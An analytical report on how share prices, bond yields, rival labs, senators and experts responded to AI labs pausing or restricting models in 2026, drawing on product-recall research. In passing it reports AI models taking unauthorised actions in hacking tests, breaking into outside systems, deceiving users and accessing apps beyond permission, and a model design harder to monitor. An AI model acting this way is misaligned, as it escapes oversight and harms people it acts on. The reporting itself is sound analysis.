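| 28 April | OpenAI misses targets | −11% at worst | More than −4% | −3.5% | −3.3% |
| 24 August | Doubts about AI spending | – | – | – | −2.9% |
| 8 September | Aftermath of the GPT-6 Astra launch | +2% | Up | +15% | −2% |
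| 14 September | Calls to slow AI development | −13% at worst | – | – | −3.3% |
| 20 November | General sell-off | −16.6% at worst | – | – | −14% |
| 4 December | OpenAI misses target; Nvidia's late filing | – | – | −12% | Almost −8% |

SoftBank's largest fall in the table came on a day of general selling. From 6 October to 20 November, Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the Nasdaq index lost 17.9%. Bomey lists several causes, including the scandal around Huang, an investigation into Nvidia's accounts, tighter credit and votes against new data centres.

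The sell-off may have started earlier for other companies. Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, cites a report that dates its start to August, which would put all of OpenAI's publicly announced halts within the sell-off. A researcher who estimated normal price movements from the calmer spring would underestimate daily price swings during the sell-off, and might find a statistically significant reaction to a halt that investors hardly noticed.

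### Bond yields around model releases

The MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied government bonds, rather than company shares, around major AI model releases. Roytburg reports that long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for weeks.

Such a study assumes that faster economic growth should raise interest rates. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, estimates that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) rates. Yields should therefore rise when a new model appears if investors expect it to transform the economy. Halperin says the fall in yields suggests that, on average, the releases disappointed investors.

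Investors might instead have bought bonds because the new models made them nervous, which would also push yields down. Halperin himself mentions that fear of AI could have this effect. The two explanations imply opposite reactions to a halt. If releases disappoint investors, a halt removes one more disappointment or confirms that progress is slower than hoped, whereas if releases frighten them, a halt should calm them and raise yields.

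Bond yields are useful here because no single company's debts or scandals affect them much. But a delay of a few weeks at one lab is unlikely to change anyone's forecast for the whole economy, and inflation can easily outweigh any effect on yields. On 14 September, ten-year yields were rising with the price of oil, although by Halperin's reasoning a slowdown should have lowered real rates.

### Anthropic's own shares

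Anthropic's listing lets researchers observe a frontier lab's own share price, which has moved quite differently from those of related companies. On 25 November Anthropic rose 1%, while Oracle fell 5%, Nvidia fell 3.8% and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, fell 3%. On 4 December Anthropic rose 4% while CoreWeave fell 12%, perhaps because investors thought OpenAI's weak sales would help Anthropic. Using Amazon as a proxy for Anthropic on 25 November would have given the wrong direction, and proxies for OpenAI could mislead in the same way.

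The first direct test came on 30 November, when Amodei postponed training Anthropic's next model and the shares rose. Krüger's study of corporate good deeds would have given reason to expect a fall, since no incident had prompted the delay and shareholders might have seen it as generosity at their expense. The rise is some evidence against that expectation, and against the idea that investors always take a halt as a sign of hidden danger.

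The share price reaction is weak evidence, because the shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate how they normally move with the market. Early trading was also volatile. On 20 November, Anthropic's first full day of trading, the shares fell 8.5%, which was 3.2 percentage points more than the Nasdaq. If we guess that the standard deviation of their unexplained daily movements is 5%, a move would have to be about 10% to stand out from chance.

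Extending the event window by a day would include the 1 December news about OpenAI's difficulty in raising money, which may have helped Anthropic. Even a large rise isolated from other news would have more than one explanation. Investors may have admired the company's caution, expected it to save on computing costs, or felt relieved that the delay was only six weeks.

Amodei will decide in January whether to extend the delay, which will give researchers a second event to study in the same shares. By about mid-April 2027, Anthropic will have traded for 100 days, enough for an ordinary estimation window. OpenAI also plans to list in 2027. If either lab halted a model after that, share prices would show directly how investors value both the lab that stops and the one that continues.

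## What does one firm's recall do to its competitors?

When one firm recalls a product, its customers can switch to a competitor, which economists call a competitive gain. They may also decide that competitors' products are dangerous, which is called contagion. Both can happen at once, so a change in a competitor's sales or share price usually shows only the net effect.

For drugs, Cawley and Rizzo (2005), in *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals*, give a condition for a net gain:

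patients who switch from the withdrawn drug > users of the other drugs who quit + new patients who never start

In a hypothetical example, a company withdraws a drug that 100,000 people take. Another 200,000 people take competing drugs, and a million more might start taking one. If 40% of the withdrawn drug's users switch to competing drugs, 5% of the competitors' users quit and 1% of the potential users decide against starting, the competitors gain 40,000 patients and lose 20,000 current or potential ones. If people think the whole class of drugs is dangerous, those percentages might be 20%, 15% and 2%. The competitors would then gain 20,000 patients and lose 50,000 current or potential ones.

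Customers can most easily switch to products similar to the recalled one, but they are also most likely to suspect those products of the same problem. Similarity can therefore increase both the sales competitors gain and the suspicion they face. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether people blame the firm or something its competitors share, such as an ingredient, a production method or a technology.

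### Competitors' share prices

Jarrell and Peltzman studied drug withdrawals between 1974 and 1982 and found that other drug companies' shares fell by an average of 1% in the two weeks around the bad news that led to a withdrawal. They also found that carmakers lost value when a competitor recalled cars. But according to Cawley and Rizzo, Ahmed and colleagues found that competitors' shares had risen significantly five days after drug withdrawals between 1966 and 1998.

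The studies may disagree partly because they looked at different competitors. Ahmed and colleagues studied direct competitors, which could take over the withdrawn drug's patients. A drug company that sells nothing to those patients has little to gain, but it still suffers if regulators become stricter.

Results from studies of many industries also conflict. Kini and colleagues found weakly negative returns for competitors in their 816 recalls, and competitors did worse when the recalling firm did worse. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, a study of 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014, found short-term gains for competitors. An average close to zero may combine recalls that helped competitors with others that hurt them.

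The recalling firm's main suppliers fared worse than its competitors. Kini and colleagues found that the suppliers' shares lost an average of 1.23% over eleven days, and more if they had invested heavily in serving that customer. A data-centre company that builds for a single AI lab is in a similar position.

Harm seems most likely to spread to competitors after an accident that casts doubt on a whole technology. Cawley and Rizzo cite research showing that nuclear energy companies' shares fell after the 1979 Three Mile Island meltdown, and that airlines' shares fell after a competitor's crash.

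### What customers do

Cawley and Rizzo used a national American health survey from 1996 to 2002 to study how patients reacted to drug withdrawals. In six drug classes where a company had withdrawn a product, they compared use of the remaining drugs before and after each withdrawal.

After a withdrawal, use of the remaining drugs fell in four drug classes. The odds that a person took one of the remaining obesity drugs were 33% lower a year after the withdrawal of Pondimin and Redux, and 56% lower after three years. Use of heartburn and cholesterol drugs rose by about half within a year of a withdrawal, but it had already been rising.

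The declines are weaker evidence of contagion than they look. Posicor, one of the withdrawn drugs, had only 0.3% of the market for its class of blood-pressure drugs, so its withdrawal probably did not cause the 11% fall in the odds of using the others. The obesity drugs are a more plausible case, because Pondimin and Redux had 47% of their market and their withdrawal was front-page news. But doctors had often prescribed them with phentermine, one of the remaining drugs, in a combination known as fen-phen. Some patients may have stopped taking phentermine because they could no longer get the drug they took with it, even if they did not fear phentermine itself.

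Toy recalls in 2007 provide better evidence that customers notice what products have in common. Most of that year's American toy recalls were for lead, usually in paint, and nearly all the recalled toys came from China, where most of the industry manufactured. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found large sales losses at companies that had recalled nothing. In their 2009 working paper, they estimate that these companies sold about 25% fewer infant and preschool toys at Christmas 2007 than two years earlier.

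That estimate depends on what sales would have been without the recalls, which is hard to know in a business driven by fashion. Sales in the whole infant and preschool market fell 25% from Christmas 2006 to Christmas 2007 after adjusting for each year's first-quarter sales, but only 13% without that adjustment. Some parents may also have been turning to video games for reasons unrelated to the recalls.

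Two of the recalls show more directly how the effect on competitors depends on the similarity of their products. After RC2 recalled Thomas the Tank Engine trains, its sales of Thomas vehicles fell 58.5%, and other companies' fell 42.9%. After Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures, its sales of Dora figures and playsets fell 53%, but other companies' sales of different kinds of Dora toy rose by more than 40%. Thomas toys are nearly all trains and accessories, so parents could easily confuse other companies' toys with the recalled ones or suspect them too, whereas Dora products include umbrellas and electronic learning games. Parents apparently still wanted Dora toys and chose a kind they had no reason to distrust.

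Shares in toy companies without a recall fell 7.6% between late May and the end of 2007, compared with 25.6% for companies with one. Freedman and colleagues could not trace the losses at companies without a recall to particular announcements, because 23 of the 25 recalls they studied shared a 21-day window with another recall.

### Blame by nationality

Car buyers seem to group manufacturers by country, even when the fault is unrelated to nationality. *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, by Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis (2016), tracks online discussion of 48 car models made by Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler. Borah and Tellis followed more than 1,000 websites for 18 months and used software to classify comments as positive or negative, according to the University of Washington's *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms' rivals, too* (2015).

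Borah and Tellis found that a Toyota recall increased complaints about Honda and Nissan but reduced complaints about Chrysler, whose sales and market value rose for a time. Chrysler was the only American company in the study, so something about it other than its nationality could explain the difference. Recalls by a dominant brand also harmed weaker brands more than weaker brands' recalls harmed the dominant brand.

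The effect on sales looks more important than the effect on share prices. The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017) reports that a 1% rise in concerns about one model cost a competing model $3.8 million in monthly sales. Online talk about one company's recall reduced a competitor's market value by an average of $7.3 million over six days, which is less than 0.1% for a company worth $10 billion.

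Volkswagen's emissions scandal let researchers separate contagion from competitive gain. In September 2015 the American environmental regulator accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) compares the American sales growth of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, which the regulator had not accused, with that of non-German brands before and after the scandal. The three German brands' growth fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the others, and by 8.4 points when diesel cars were left out, so a general move away from diesel explains little of the decline.

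Bachmann and colleagues then modelled which cars buyers would choose instead of a Volkswagen, using surveys that asked people for their second choice. They estimated that damage to the reputation of German cars cut the other German brands' sales by 34.6%, while customers leaving Volkswagen raised them by 11.0%, for a net loss of 23.5%. Non-German brands gained less than 1% from Volkswagen's lost customers, because German cars were the closest substitutes.

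The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The estimated damage to reputation is significant only at the 10% level in the main version of the model, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly no effect to about twice the estimate. The simpler comparison of growth rates is more precise and suggests a much smaller net loss.

Buyers had no apparent reason to distrust BMW. The university tests that eventually exposed Volkswagen included one BMW, which passed. Bachmann and colleagues also found no surge in internet searches about BMW or Mercedes, which suggests that few people suspected either company of the same fraud. Instead, "German engineering" had become a less attractive label. A competitor can therefore suffer contagion even when good evidence shows that its own product is sound.

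### Why car recalls come in clusters

If one firm's recall changes how investors treat the next, firms have a reason to watch each other before announcing their own. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) studied the timing of 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73% fell in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with a leading recall followed by an average of 7.6 others.

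They identified the clusters with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. In simplified form, the version for recalls is:

recall rate today = background rate + the sum of θe<sup>−ωt</sup> over competitors' recent recalls

Here t is the number of days since a competitor's recall, θ (theta) is how much that recall initially raises the rate, and ω (omega) is how quickly the effect fades. The background rate accounts for differences between companies and car models and for each quarter's general level of recalls.

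Suppose the background rate is 0.10 recalls a day, θ is 0.06 and ω is 0.1. Two days after a competitor's recall, the extra rate is about 0.05, so the total is 0.15, and a recall on that day has a one-in-three chance of being a following recall. By the tenth day the extra rate has dropped to 0.02, and the chance is below one in five. θ and ω aren't known in advance, so a computer provisionally sorts the recalls into leading and following, estimates the rates from that sorting, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

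The clusters are looser than the 73% figure suggests. A typical cluster had one recall every four days, compared with an average of one every 5.6 days over the whole 48 years. About 265 clusters of 34 days each would cover roughly half of that period, so nearly three-quarters of the recalls fell in about half of the days.

A separate check also suggests the effect is modest. A recall raised the chance of another by 2% to 8% of its usual level on each of the next 15 days, with no clear effect after that. At the average rate of recalls, that adds up to about one extra recall for every ten. Many of the recalls that the model classes as following another would therefore probably have happened at about the same time anyway.

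### The penalty for going first

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the stock market penalty was up to 67% larger for a leading recall than for a following one. In this table of cumulative abnormal returns, the simple averages differ by much more than that over some periods and hardly at all over others.

| Days around the recall | Leading | Following | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
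| 1 before to 1 after | −0.28% | −0.09% | 0.19 |
| 1 before to 5 after | −0.89% | −0.22% | 0.67 |
| 5 before to 10 after | −0.44% | −0.17% | 0.27 |
| 5 before to 25 after | −0.07% | −0.04% | 0.03 |

For a company worth $30 billion, the largest gap is about $200 million. But it almost disappears within a month, so letting another company go first would add little to long-run value, though it would help a manager who worries about the next week's share price more.

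These averages may be less reliable than they look. No recall in the study has an abnormal return below −0.81% over eleven days, yet Gao, Xie and colleagues note in *Should Ad Spending Increase or Decrease Before a Recall Announcement* that Toyota's shares fell 22% in two weeks after a recall in 2010. An individual carmaker's shares often move by more than 1% in a day, so the study may have averaged or rescaled the returns. The finding that leading recalls cost more is probably more reliable than any estimate of how much more.

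The advantage of following also fades. A company that recalled a car soon after the leader suffered a smaller penalty than one that did so near the end of the cluster. The leader's penalty was larger when the industry had gone longer without a cluster, perhaps because a recall attracts more attention after a quiet period.

### A model of waiting

Mukherjee and colleagues explain the clusters with a model of two firms that each have a defective product. In each period, a firm can recall its product and accept the fall in its share price, or wait and pay the rising cost of leaving the product on the market. Waiting gives the other firm a chance to recall first.

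Suppose a firm would lose 100 by recalling first now, 102 by recalling first next month, or 60 by following a competitor's recall next month. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the competitor will recall in the meantime, its expected loss next month is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 102 = 89.4. Waiting saves 10.6, so the firm will wait if a month of injuries, claims and repairs is likely to cost it less than that.

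Once the competitor has recalled, the firm should recall immediately, because following now costs 60 and waiting would bring a larger penalty and another month of claims. The model therefore predicts a long silence followed by a burst of recalls.

If the firms expect to pay for little of the harm to their customers, both may keep waiting, each hoping the other will issue a recall first.

### Do carmakers wait on purpose?

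Carmakers often have time to prepare for a recall because they expect it months or years before they announce it, according to Gao and colleagues. Six large carmakers initiated 61.8% of their own recalls between 2005 and 2012. When the regulator opens a case, its preliminary investigation takes an average of 120 days and the engineering analysis takes about another year.

*Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021), the University of Notre Dame's account of the research, presents delay as an established fact, although it adds that companies may be doing it "consciously or unconsciously." The clustering of recalls does not by itself show that companies delay them. A competitor's recall might prompt a company to announce one it had been holding back, but it might also prompt the company to finish an honest investigation sooner. Clustering would delay safety fixes in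 the first case and speed them up in the second.

Recalls could also cluster without any strategy, because carmakers that buy the same faulty part from a shared supplier will discover the fault at about the same time. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) point out, for example, that when General Motors offered incentives to car buyers in 2010 after Toyota's accelerator-pedal recall, some of GM's own heavily advertised brands used the same pedal.

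However, shared parts do not seem to explain most clusters. Mukherjee and colleagues sorted the recalls into 15 types of component, such as brakes and seat belts. At least one following recall involved the same type of component as the leading one in only 81 of 266 clusters (30%). If all 15 types were equally common, chance would produce a match in about 40% of clusters.

Regulators' attention is harder to rule out. After one serious recall, officials may press other companies to settle open cases, journalists may look for similar stories, and drivers may report faults they had ignored. The Hawkes model allows for changes from one quarter to the next, but a month-long burst of attention would look the same as companies copying each other.

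The penalty for following may also be smaller simply because investors had already lowered the company's share price on the day of the leading recall, as may happen when injury reports precede a consumer goods recall. Leading recalls also tended to be larger and to come from bigger companies. Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted for both, but apparently not for how dangerous the defect was.

The most direct test would measure how long companies take to recall a product after learning of a defect. If they wait for a competitor to recall first, the delay should be longest for those that recall just after one. American carmakers do not have to report when they learned of a defect, according to Kaitlin Wowak, who co-wrote the study. Makers of drugs and medical devices do, and Wowak suggests extending the requirement to cars. The current evidence supports the view that carmakers have a motive to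 wait and some tendency to recall together, but it does not establish that they delay deliberately.

### Two predictions for an industry whose first firm stops

The car evidence suggests that the first firm to halt a model will face the largest penalty, especially if the industry has been quiet for a long time. Investors have no similar halt to compare it with, and the firm gets all the attention. If the firm is also the market leader, Borah and Tellis's results suggest that its competitors will suffer more contagion than if a smaller firm had halted a model.

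The second prediction is that other firms lose less by stopping soon afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues support this with their finding that drug withdrawals cost less when many companies withdraw the same type of drug. Anthropic disclosed its own training pause 13 days after OpenAI's in August 2026, well within the length of a typical cluster of car recalls.

The second prediction depends on what people blame for the first halt. If AI agents escape their test environments at one lab, investors may suspect that every lab has the same problem, so a competitor that also pauses tells them little new. If the fault seems specific to one lab's model, competitors can win that lab's customers. A competitor that then paused would give up those sales and give investors a new reason to suspect its own model.

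The carmakers in the recall model all had a defect they would eventually have to deal with, so they only had to decide when to act. A lab that believes its AI model is safe can carry on without stopping. If no other lab stops within a few weeks, the advantage of following will probably have faded, and the next lab to stop will again face the larger penalty for going first.

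## How did rival labs and critics interpret the AI halts?

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman called its presentation "fear-based marketing." By September, OpenAI had restricted two models of its own. Each lab gains if the public distrusts the other and gives up nothing by criticizing it, so a rival's actions after a halt are usually better evidence of its beliefs than its statements.

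### The charge of publicity

Critics made a similar accusation against OpenAI in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, said the company was hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder to reproduce. Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time, so he has faced this criticism at both companies. The lack of serious misuse later that year did not settle the argument, because it could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the slow release contained it.

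The danger from Mythos is easier to check, because people outside Anthropic have tested a later version. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. For example, the models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Mythos 5, which was running without its usual safeguards. The results still make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, but the company could have exaggerated it, or described it accurately and welcomed the publicity.

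In June 2026 Anthropic published a blog post that warned about models improving themselves and, according to Axios, called for a global pause in AI development. Fudan University describes a narrower proposal, a mechanism for the leading labs to slow or pause training together so that alignment research has time to catch up. Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause alone in February, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

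A joint pause would hurt Anthropic less than a unilateral one and would help whichever lab was ahead keep its lead. Proposing one is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a real loss. But a lab that sincerely feared less careful rivals would also propose a joint pause.

Anthropic's investors disagreed about its warnings. Some wanted Amodei to tone them down, according to a report in The Information cited by Axios, while another told Axios they were credible. The complaints are some evidence against the view that the warnings are marketing, since investors would be unlikely to object to publicity they thought was raising the company's value. The warnings could still help Anthropic recruit researchers or win over regulators.

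Amodei answered his critics in August with a long post on X, a platform he rarely uses. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) describes the post as a defence of Anthropic's position on regulation and the way it talks about risk. In November, Amodei (2026) argued more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold back a model "when something looks wrong." On this view, which also suits Anthropic's business, a company can warn about AI and build it without contradicting itself.

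### How restricted releases spread

OpenAI first followed Anthropic in restricting a release in June, under government pressure. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which gives this account, traces the order to an undisclosed security concern that turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The department lifted its restrictions on 30 June.

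On 26 June OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6. Altman had told staff two days earlier that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to release the model to a small group of partners first, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). The government had just forced Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, to withdraw two products, so OpenAI had good reason to agree whatever it thought of Anthropic's caution.

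The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra in September is better evidence of OpenAI's own views, because the company's tests prompted it. Semafor reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos the day the rollout began, so OpenAI had also just been reminded of what officials might do. Altman may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have found restricted release useful. Either way, OpenAI can no longer treat the practice itself as a sign of marketing.

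### Which lab disclosed what first?

Between July and September, the two companies repeatedly responded to each other's disclosures or made opposite statements within days.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face | – |
| 30 July | – | Discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| 7 August | Announces that it is slowing Astra | – |
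| 14 August | – | Says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 18 August | Discloses its training pauses | – |
| 31 August | – | Discloses its own training pauses |
| 1 September | Warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt users | Releases models that it says will interrupt users less |
| 3 September | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | – |

Anthropic says OpenAI's first disclosure, the Hugging Face announcement, prompted it to search its own records, where it found the three break-ins. It published them nine days after OpenAI's announcement and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. Anthropic seems to have discovered the break-ins only because of OpenAI's disclosure, rather than knowing about them and waiting for a rival to go first.

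OpenAI's disclosure of its training pause is harder to interpret. Axios reported that on 14 August Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report. OpenAI disclosed its pauses four days later, so the two labs appeared to have chosen opposite courses. An AI analyst had already told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that Anthropic would probably reach artificial general intelligence first if it alone refused to pause.

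The training pause that Anthropic disclosed on 31 August had probably begun by 14 August. This does not strictly contradict what the company said on 14 August, because closing the riskiest training environments is different from pausing its most capable models altogether. The report also assessed risks only up to 15 July, before Anthropic had found the break-ins. But for 17 days the company left the public with the impression that it had not needed to slow down.

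The lab may have wanted to finish fixing the problem before describing it. It may also have delayed because it was preparing to sell shares and had presented its safeguards as a reason not to pause. The dates are consistent with both explanations.

### Was Anthropic right that it did not need to pause?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in its models is low. It lists several ways this argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low."

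According to The Next Web, a more serious admission was that the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic's argument against a pause assumed that it would follow its safeguards, but its own report described a long lapse in an important one.

The admission made the report more believable to some readers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He adds that this holds only if the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it," which readers cannot check.

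The same report revealed a model, "Model 2," that Anthropic had no plans to release. *Anthropic自曝"私藏核武器"，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, treats this as familiar publicity. Anthropic had said much the same about Mythos in April, then gave it to selected partners and later released Fable 5. Anthropic may instead have thought Model 2 too small an improvement to justify another product. On one index of general ability quoted in the article, the first version of Mythos scored 158.9, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Model 2 scored 162.8.

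METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, later agreed with Anthropic that the models it had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The claim that no full pause was necessary is therefore still plausible, but Anthropic seems to have been too confident about how far it was from its own limits.

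A second review is weaker evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could check Anthropic's reasoning but not whether it had described its models and safeguards accurately. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

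### Qualified approval of OpenAI's August pause

In the first week of August, before OpenAI announced a slowdown, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said at a cybersecurity conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security," according to Axios. After the fuller disclosure on 18 August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities outpaced its work on safety.

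Helen Toner, whose paper on costly signals Altman had once objected to, was among those who approved of the pause. Axios reports that she called it a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. In her view, a lab should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of stopping for a fixed period. Her approval is somewhat more credible because she had voted to dismiss Altman when she was a board member and had little reason to flatter him.

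Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought the effort was genuine, but for a practical reason: he said more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. If Freedman was right, the pause had a commercial benefit that depended on employees believing in it. Employees would have been hard to fool because they could see what had stopped, so a halt that keeps worried researchers is more convincing than one that only impresses outsiders.

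Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the temporary changes by OpenAI and Anthropic "a good first step." He told Nolan that labs should slow down in predictable ways that outsiders can verify, and should use the time to build controls that prevent harm, which he thought were still missing. A pseudonymous commentator known as Roon credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter from lab employees, but wished that labs would act before losing control of their models. The timing suggests that the letter was not the only cause, because OpenAI's first restrictions came immediately after the Hugging Face hack.

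Others thought a pause by one company was too little. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause." He wanted governments to stop labs from creating superhuman autonomous systems. His criticism differs from the charge that OpenAI paused for publicity, because it applies even if OpenAI was sincere.

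### Opposite messages to customers

On 1 September the two labs seemed to swap their usual roles. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It said its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

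OpenAI warned the same day that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, even tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before it continued, while tasks running through outside developers' software would simply stop.

These messages are poor evidence that OpenAI had become the more careful lab. Anthropic was loosening safeguards that customers had found too strict, while OpenAI was adding new ones to a more dangerous model. The 85% figure also doesn't show how many dangerous questions the filter still catches, which matters most for safety. Suppose a filter used to interrupt 100 questions, ten of them dangerous, and now interrupts 15. If those 15 include all ten dangerous questions, the filter is more accurate and no less safe, but if they include only five, half the dangerous questions now get through.

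Anthropic was trying to win customers. 第一财经's *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026) reports that it cut the price of reusing text that a model has already processed by 75%. The saving was smaller than it looked because, at its highest setting, Fable 5.1 produced 1.7 times as much output as Fable 5 and cost 20% more per task on a standard set of tests. Customers had complained about both cost and refusals, so Anthropic might have made these changes even if OpenAI had never paused.

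OpenAI's caution in August did not make its later claims about its own product reliable. It kept a sober tone for two days, then launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" and reported the highest score the model had reached at any effort setting. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that labs can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, which is "better for their marketing."

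### Senators object to the model OpenAI released

Critics soon noticed that a pause meant partly to improve monitoring had ended with a model harder to monitor. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, calls this an uncomfortable trade-off. The design firm ZURB attributes the difficulty to opaque recurrence, in which the model repeats some of its reasoning internally instead of writing out each step. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the groups that reviewed the Hugging Face hack, warned of "a race to the bottom on architectures." If a less readable design makes one lab's models faster or cheaper, competitors will have a reason to copy it.

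Senator Richard Blumenthal told Altman in a 9 September letter that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures (U.S. Senate, 2026). He also objected that Astra was "even less auditable" than its predecessors.

A day later Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to say by 17 September what standard of risk it had applied when it approved Astra's release, whether government agencies had evaluated the model, and whether there had been further incidents. He wrote that OpenAI should stop offering the model to the public if it could not show that the model could be monitored safely, according to *美国参议员致信OpenAI* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体.

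### Reactions to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Van Hollen was still waiting for answers when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. He welcomed the decision but said that without compulsory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing," according to a copy of his post in lamplighter's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026). The cancellation did not address his main complaint, because the model he had asked OpenAI to reconsider was still on sale.

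Academics who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* also approved of the decision but did not want so much to depend on the company. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance group at Oxford, called it "great news" and asked for independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing down was beside the point and that governments should set enforceable limits.

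Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, found it odd to debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders could therefore agree that a lab should withhold a model with these faults without knowing how serious the faults were.

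None of these experts or politicians suggested that OpenAI was hiding a weak product or preparing a share sale. The share-sale explanation fits poorly because Altman had been leaning towards postponing the listing to 2027 since June and had ruled out 2026 by mid-September. OpenAI still needed private investors, who might value a reputation for care but might equally dislike a cancelled product.

The possibility that the product was weak is harder to dismiss. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. With three recent models on sale, it could drop a disappointing fourth and still have something new for customers. But OpenAI described GPT-6.1 as better at writing and at difficult tasks, and a company looking for an excuse would be unlikely to announce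 that its model deceived people. Comparisons by early testers or OpenAI's sales forecasts would help settle this, but neither is public.

### Did other labs take advantage?

In Ding's model of safety warnings, a rival may speed up its research when a leading lab reports a danger. There is little evidence about whether this happened in 2026. 第一财经 mentions market reports that Google was developing a model with stronger programming skills to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google had reason to do that even without the halts.

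Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observes that OpenAI had fallen behind the release pace of its rivals and of open-weight developers. Other companies therefore kept releasing models while OpenAI slowed down, though they may not have sped up. It remains unclear whether Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese lab moved a release date set before the halt, which would be a clear response. The pauses lasted only weeks, much less time than it takes to develop a new model, so a rival could at most have released a nearly finished model early.

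### Which interpretations held up?

The August pause did more than generate publicity. OpenAI said on 18 August that its new monitoring should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and in the September incident an alarm came within 15 minutes. The company also stopped training again and abandoned the run involved, which would be an expensive step to take just for appearances.

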